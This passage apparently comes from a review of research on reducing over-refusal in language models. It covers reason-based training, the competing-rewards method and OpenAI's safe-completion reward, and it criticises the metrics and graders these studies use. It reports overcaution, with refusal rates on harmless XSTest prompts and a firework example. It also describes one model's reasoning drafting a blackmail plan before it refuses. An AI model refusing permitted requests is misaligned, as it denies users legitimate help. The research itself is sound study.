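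Training on reasons alone made the models slightly more likely to comply with harmful requests. Llama complied with 6% of the MaliciousInstruct requests, up from 2%, and Mistral 7B with 6%, up from none. On four sets of jailbreak prompts, which use tricks to get around a model's safety training, the two versions did about equally well. Giving reasons also reduced over-refusal without fine-tuning. With example answers in its prompt, Llama complied with 81% of XSTest prompts when the examples gave only reasons and 52% when they used stock refusals.

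Readers may like the new refusals less. When asked how to blow up a house, the model trained on reasons replied that doing so was "highly illegal and dangerous", without explicitly refusing to help. If Arena voters penalise ethical refusals for moralising, as Pasch suggests, they could prefer an apology to this style.

### Rewarding harmful reasoning and a safe answer

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which should help them distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, found that four open models made little use of their reasoning for this. On harmful prompts, the reasoning rarely explored how to carry out the request, and when it did, the final answer tended to be harmful too.

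Kim and Kumar's method, published in June 2026, rewards a model for thinking through a harmful request and then answering safely. They expect a model that has worked out what a burglar would need to be better at seeing that the owner of the shed is asking for something else. On harmful prompts, the two rewards are

reward for the reasoning = the smaller of its harm score and 0.3,

reward for the answer = 1 − its harm score.

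OpenAI's moderation filter produces the harm scores, and the cap of 0.3 means the model gets no extra reward for reasoning more extreme than that. On harmless prompts, the model is instead rewarded for helpfulness. This reward is the average of a reward model's score and the verdict of a GPT-5-mini judge that checks for refusals.

Adding the two rewards and applying the total to the whole response made the reasoning more harmful even on harmless prompts, and made the answers to those prompts less helpful. Kim and Kumar therefore applied one reward only to the reasoning and the other only to the answer. In one example, the resulting model writes a plan to blackmail someone, adds that this is illegal, and then refuses and suggests where a victim could get help. A developer would presumably have to hide such reasoning from users.

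To measure safety, they used two automated attacks on harmful prompts and counted how often the model resisted. To measure compliance, they counted the answers that weren't refusals on XSTest and two similar sets. They summarised both with

combined score = √((safety² + compliance²) / 2).

Their 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.930. Applying the same rewards to the whole response gave 0.910, and rewarding only the answer's safety, without a reward for harmful reasoning, gave 0.892. They conclude that the method reduces over-refusal without making the model less safe.

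The combined score is a poor measure of over-refusal, though, because squaring favours lopsided results. A model that resists 70% of attacks and answers 70% of harmless prompts scores 0.70, while a model that refuses everything scores 0.71.

Kim and Kumar had the model continue reasoning that began with several harmful sentences written by another model. On two sets of harmful prompts, the model's answers averaged safety scores of 0.901 and 0.815, compared with 0.869 and 0.769 for the model rewarded only for safe answers. Practice at recovering from harmful reasoning seems to have helped when that reasoning came from another model.

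### Scoring the output instead of the decision to refuse

OpenAI trained its older models to classify a request as safe or unsafe and then comply or refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how much that decision can depend on wording. They asked o3 how to ignite a firework material from a distance, using two wordings that requested the same information. The model answered the neutral wording with full technical details and the more suspicious one with a one-line refusal.

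For GPT-5, OpenAI used a method called safe completion, which scores what the model writes:

reward = helpfulness × safety.

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Safety is 1 for an answer that follows the content policy, 0 for a serious violation and in between for a mild one. For example, the policy allows a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not instructions that would make a theft easier. An answer can be helpful directly, by doing the task, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well and offering a useful alternative. Here is how the reward might work for the question "How do thieves open padlocks?", with invented scores.

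| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Overview of common methods and how to choose a stronger lock | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Refusal with advice on choosing a lock | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

A bare refusal gets very little reward even though it is perfectly safe. Anthropic's 2022 labels probably rewarded such a refusal highly. Lyu and Rahmani's rules could also give the opposite result, because they don't distinguish a safe overview from dangerous instructions. If Llama took the question as a request for a method on an illegal topic, the rules would rank the overview as harmful compliance, below both refusals.

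Multiplying the scores also lets higher helpfulness make up for lower safety. An answer with a helpfulness of 0.9 and a safety of 0.8 would earn 0.72, slightly more than the fully safe overview. This kind of reward therefore doesn't strictly confine the model to safe answers, and its effect depends heavily on how much mild violations lower the safety score.

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, and compared o3 with GPT-5. They generated four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. Safe-completion training made answers safer on prompts that could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and kept safety similar on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. It also made the answers more helpful and the remaining safety failures less severe.

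The comparison between the two matched versions is good evidence that the training caused these changes. It is weaker evidence about over-refusal because the main measures are safety and helpfulness, not how often a model refuses harmless requests. The researchers also average helpfulness only over safe answers, so the two versions' averages can cover different prompts.

In the fireworks example, GPT-5, trained with safe completion, declined to give the figures that o3 had supplied under the older training. It pointed to safety standards and the manufacturer's data instead. Pasch would classify that as an ethical refusal. Such a reply may still be an improvement for users, since the participants who rated refusals preferred those that gave reasons or alternatives over a flat no.

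*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research that aims to replace bare refusals with safe, informative responses. Its own method keeps the refusal but steers the wording towards explanations and constructive alternatives. This can make a needless refusal less frustrating, but the person still doesn't get the answer.

### Detectors, seeds and graders

Lyu and Rahmani counted a response as a refusal if its first 400 characters matched one of eight patterns, such as "I can't" or "I'm sorry". A helpful answer with "I can't" in its opening would count as a refusal, and the reply that blowing up a house is "highly illegal and dangerous" would count as an answer. A change in training could therefore lower the measured refusal rate just by changing how refusals begin. This probably doesn't explain the 5-point gap between the rules and the judge, because new wording should also have lowered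 the measured rate on toxic prompts.

The 95% interval for that gap, 4.7 to 5.5 points, comes from five training runs on one fixed set of pairs, so it covers only the randomness of training. In Lyu and Rahmani's experiments, interpreting each prompt only once led to a 3-point drop with all 465 pairs and a 4.1-point drop with 443 of them. Removing 22 pairs therefore changed the estimate by more than we would expect from the variation between seeds. Kim and Kumar trained four models with each method but averaged their weights into one model before testing, so their main comparison doesn't measure how much the results vary between runs.

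Several of these studies used the same model in both training and grading. Llama 3.3 70B rewrote the safety answers for *Refuse without Refusal* and then judged whether the trained models had complied. Kim and Kumar used OpenAI's moderation filter as a training reward and to grade the answers that followed the harmful reasoning. If the filter misses a kind of harm, training can push a model towards it, and the final test will miss it too. Yuan and colleagues reduced this risk by adding human reviewers to their automated graders. *Refuse without Refusal* checked its judge against human labels and repeated the safety evaluation with GPT-5.1, which showed the same overall trend.

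The models' starting points also differ. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on data that included stock refusals, failed to comply fully with 61% of XSTest's harmless prompts, while most of the released models listed earlier refused fewer than 5% of them. A developer whose model already answers nearly all such prompts can't gain 30 points by rewriting its safety data, though doing so might still help with requests XSTest doesn't cover, such as translating a court ruling on a violent crime.
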